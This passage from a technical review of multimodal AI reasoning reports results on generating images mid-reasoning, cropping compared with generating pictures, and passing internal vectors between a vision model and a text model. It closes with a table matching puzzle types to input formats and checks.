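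The benefit often faded on harder puzzles. With a perfect grid, Nano Banana 2 solved 70% of the easy puzzles with parked cars, 10% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. Mazes were an exception for some stronger models, and Qwen3.6-Plus went from 0% to 98% on hard mazes.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is understanding pictures rather than producing them, because the open-weight unified models did badly even with perfect visual aids. But most of those models scored so close to zero that any benefit from better drawings would have been hard to detect. Nano Banana 2 did improve on easy mazes, from 55% with its own grid to 85% with a perfect one, so drawing errors were also holding it back.

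Drawing while reasoning works less well with photographs and charts. Yu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Can image generation help visual reasoning?*, tested 13 combinations of a vision-language model and an image generator in November 2026. The model first wrote a hint describing a picture that would help, the generator made it, and the model answered using both the original and the generated picture. Compared with answering directly, accuracy fell in 106 of 130 comparisons, by 3.7 points on average. It fell most, by 21 points on average, on questions about small objects in large photographs. In one example, the generated picture replaced a small blue stool with a large white one.

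If the hint asks for a closer look, cropping the original image is much safer than generating a new picture, because an enlarged crop may be blurry but won't change an object's colour. On 43 questions of this type, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 72.1% with a real crop and 51.2% with a generated picture.

The only consistent gain was on questions about whether an object would fit in a given place, where 12 of the 13 combinations improved. Much of this gain may have come from writing the hint rather than from drawing the imagined scene. When Yu and colleagues kept the hint but removed the generated picture, Qwen3-VL-8B scored only 1.9 points lower, a difference whose margin of error includes zero.

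The hint may have lowered scores in other cases. On the small-object questions, the same model scored 81.6% when it answered directly, 60.2% with the hint alone and 49.7% with the hint and a generated picture. The first score comes from a separate run, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests the extra planning step caused part of the drop. Yu and colleagues attributed 66% of the wrong answers they examined to a bad hint and 28% to a bad picture.

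One remedy is to generate pictures less often. When picture generation was optional, Qwen3-VL used it on 2% to 12% of questions, and its accuracy stayed within 0.7 points of the score without pictures. This avoids the loss but brings no benefit. *Model Guides You How to Draw* (2026) describes a more selective method, which estimates whether a picture will be useful from the early stages of generating it. Geometry may need such a filter too, since *How RL Unlocks the Aha Moment in Geometric Interleaved Reasoning* (2026) reports that mixing drawings into the reasoning often makes results worse there.

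### Passing vectors instead of words

When one model processes the picture and another answers the question, they usually exchange information as text. The first model can instead pass on its internal vectors, much as a visual encoder does within a single vision-language model. *Latent-Lens* (Shahdloo, Sardari and Salvaris, 2026) did this with two small models that had not been paired before. SmolVLM-256M processed the image, and the text-only Qwen2.5-0.5B produced the answer.

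SmolVLM reads the image and the question. Its 30 layers fall into three groups of ten, and the system averages the vectors within each group:

$$v_b=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{\ell\in L_b}h_\ell$$

Here $L_b$ is the set of layers in group $b$, and $h_\ell$ is the vector that layer $\ell$ produces for the last token of the input. A small trained network converts the three averages to the length of Qwen's input vectors and places them before the question. A light form of fine-tuning trains Qwen to use them, while the original weights of both models stay unchanged.

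The percentages of correct answers on CLEVR, which asks about computer-drawn scenes of simple objects, and GQA, which asks about photographs, were:

| What Qwen receives | CLEVR | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 42.4 | 46.2 |
| SmolVLM's short answer in text | 58.3 | 61.8 |
| SmolVLM's description of the relevant evidence | 69.5 | 58.2 |
| Three vectors | 81.0 | 65.4 |

Qwen had the same light fine-tuning in every row. The second row is a weak baseline because the message was usually a single word. If SmolVLM counted seven objects where there were eight, Qwen received only "7." and had no way to correct it. Prompting for evidence cut the vectors' lead on CLEVR from 22.7 points to 11.5. The lead on GQA is uncertain because the vectors' score varied by about five points between training runs.

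The vectors probably preserved something that the words lost. A simple classifier using the vectors from the last ten layers answered 70.1% of the CLEVR questions correctly, while SmolVLM itself answered 58.6% correctly. But SmolVLM had already processed the question when it produced the vectors, so they may encode much of an answer rather than a general description of the scene. These tests don't show that three vectors could hold the positions of 20 scattered dots.

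Vectors are also faster, taking 0.8 seconds per answer compared with 2.1 for text. But each new pair of models needs its own training, and nobody can read the message to check it against the picture. Shahdloo and colleagues acknowledge that such messages are harder to inspect and audit. They cite several related systems that pass internal states between language models, and one, Vision Wormhole, that sends reasoning between vision-language models through the part that normally receives images. Text remains more practical for a user who has to find out why an answer was wrong.

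### Which arrangement suits which task

The following recommendations draw on results from different models and puzzles, so they are worth trying first on a sample of one's own pictures.

| Task | What to give the model | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact measurement | The original source or a list of coordinates, with the picture's size and a tolerance for rounding | Redraw the picture from the list and look for missing or altered shapes |
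| Ambiguous figure | The picture together with a description that names the points | Ask the user which reading is right, or answer for each one |
| Path | A list of connections and a search program; if only the picture is available, number the rows and columns and mark the start and goal | Test every step of the route against the walls |
| Count | The picture, with a request for one point per object before the total; for small objects, crops of the original pixels | Plot the points on the picture to find missed and repeated objects |
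| Overall pattern | The picture for finding the rule, then text for applying it | Draw the answer and compare it with the examples |

Some questions belong in more than one row. For example, the questions about sheep and fences in MindTopo combine a path problem with a count. Giving each step its own input also makes it easier to see which step failed.
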